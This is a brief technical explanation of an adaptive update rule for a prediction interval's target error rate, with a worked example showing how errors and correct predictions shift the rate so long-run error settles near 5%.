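δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ controls the size of each adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers δₜ by 0.0095, which makes the next range wider. Each correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so the adjustments balance when one prediction in 20 is wrong. The long-run error rate therefore approaches 5% even if the inputs keep changing, although errors can cluster in short periods. A coverage check gets no feedback about its errors unless someone supplies the right answers.
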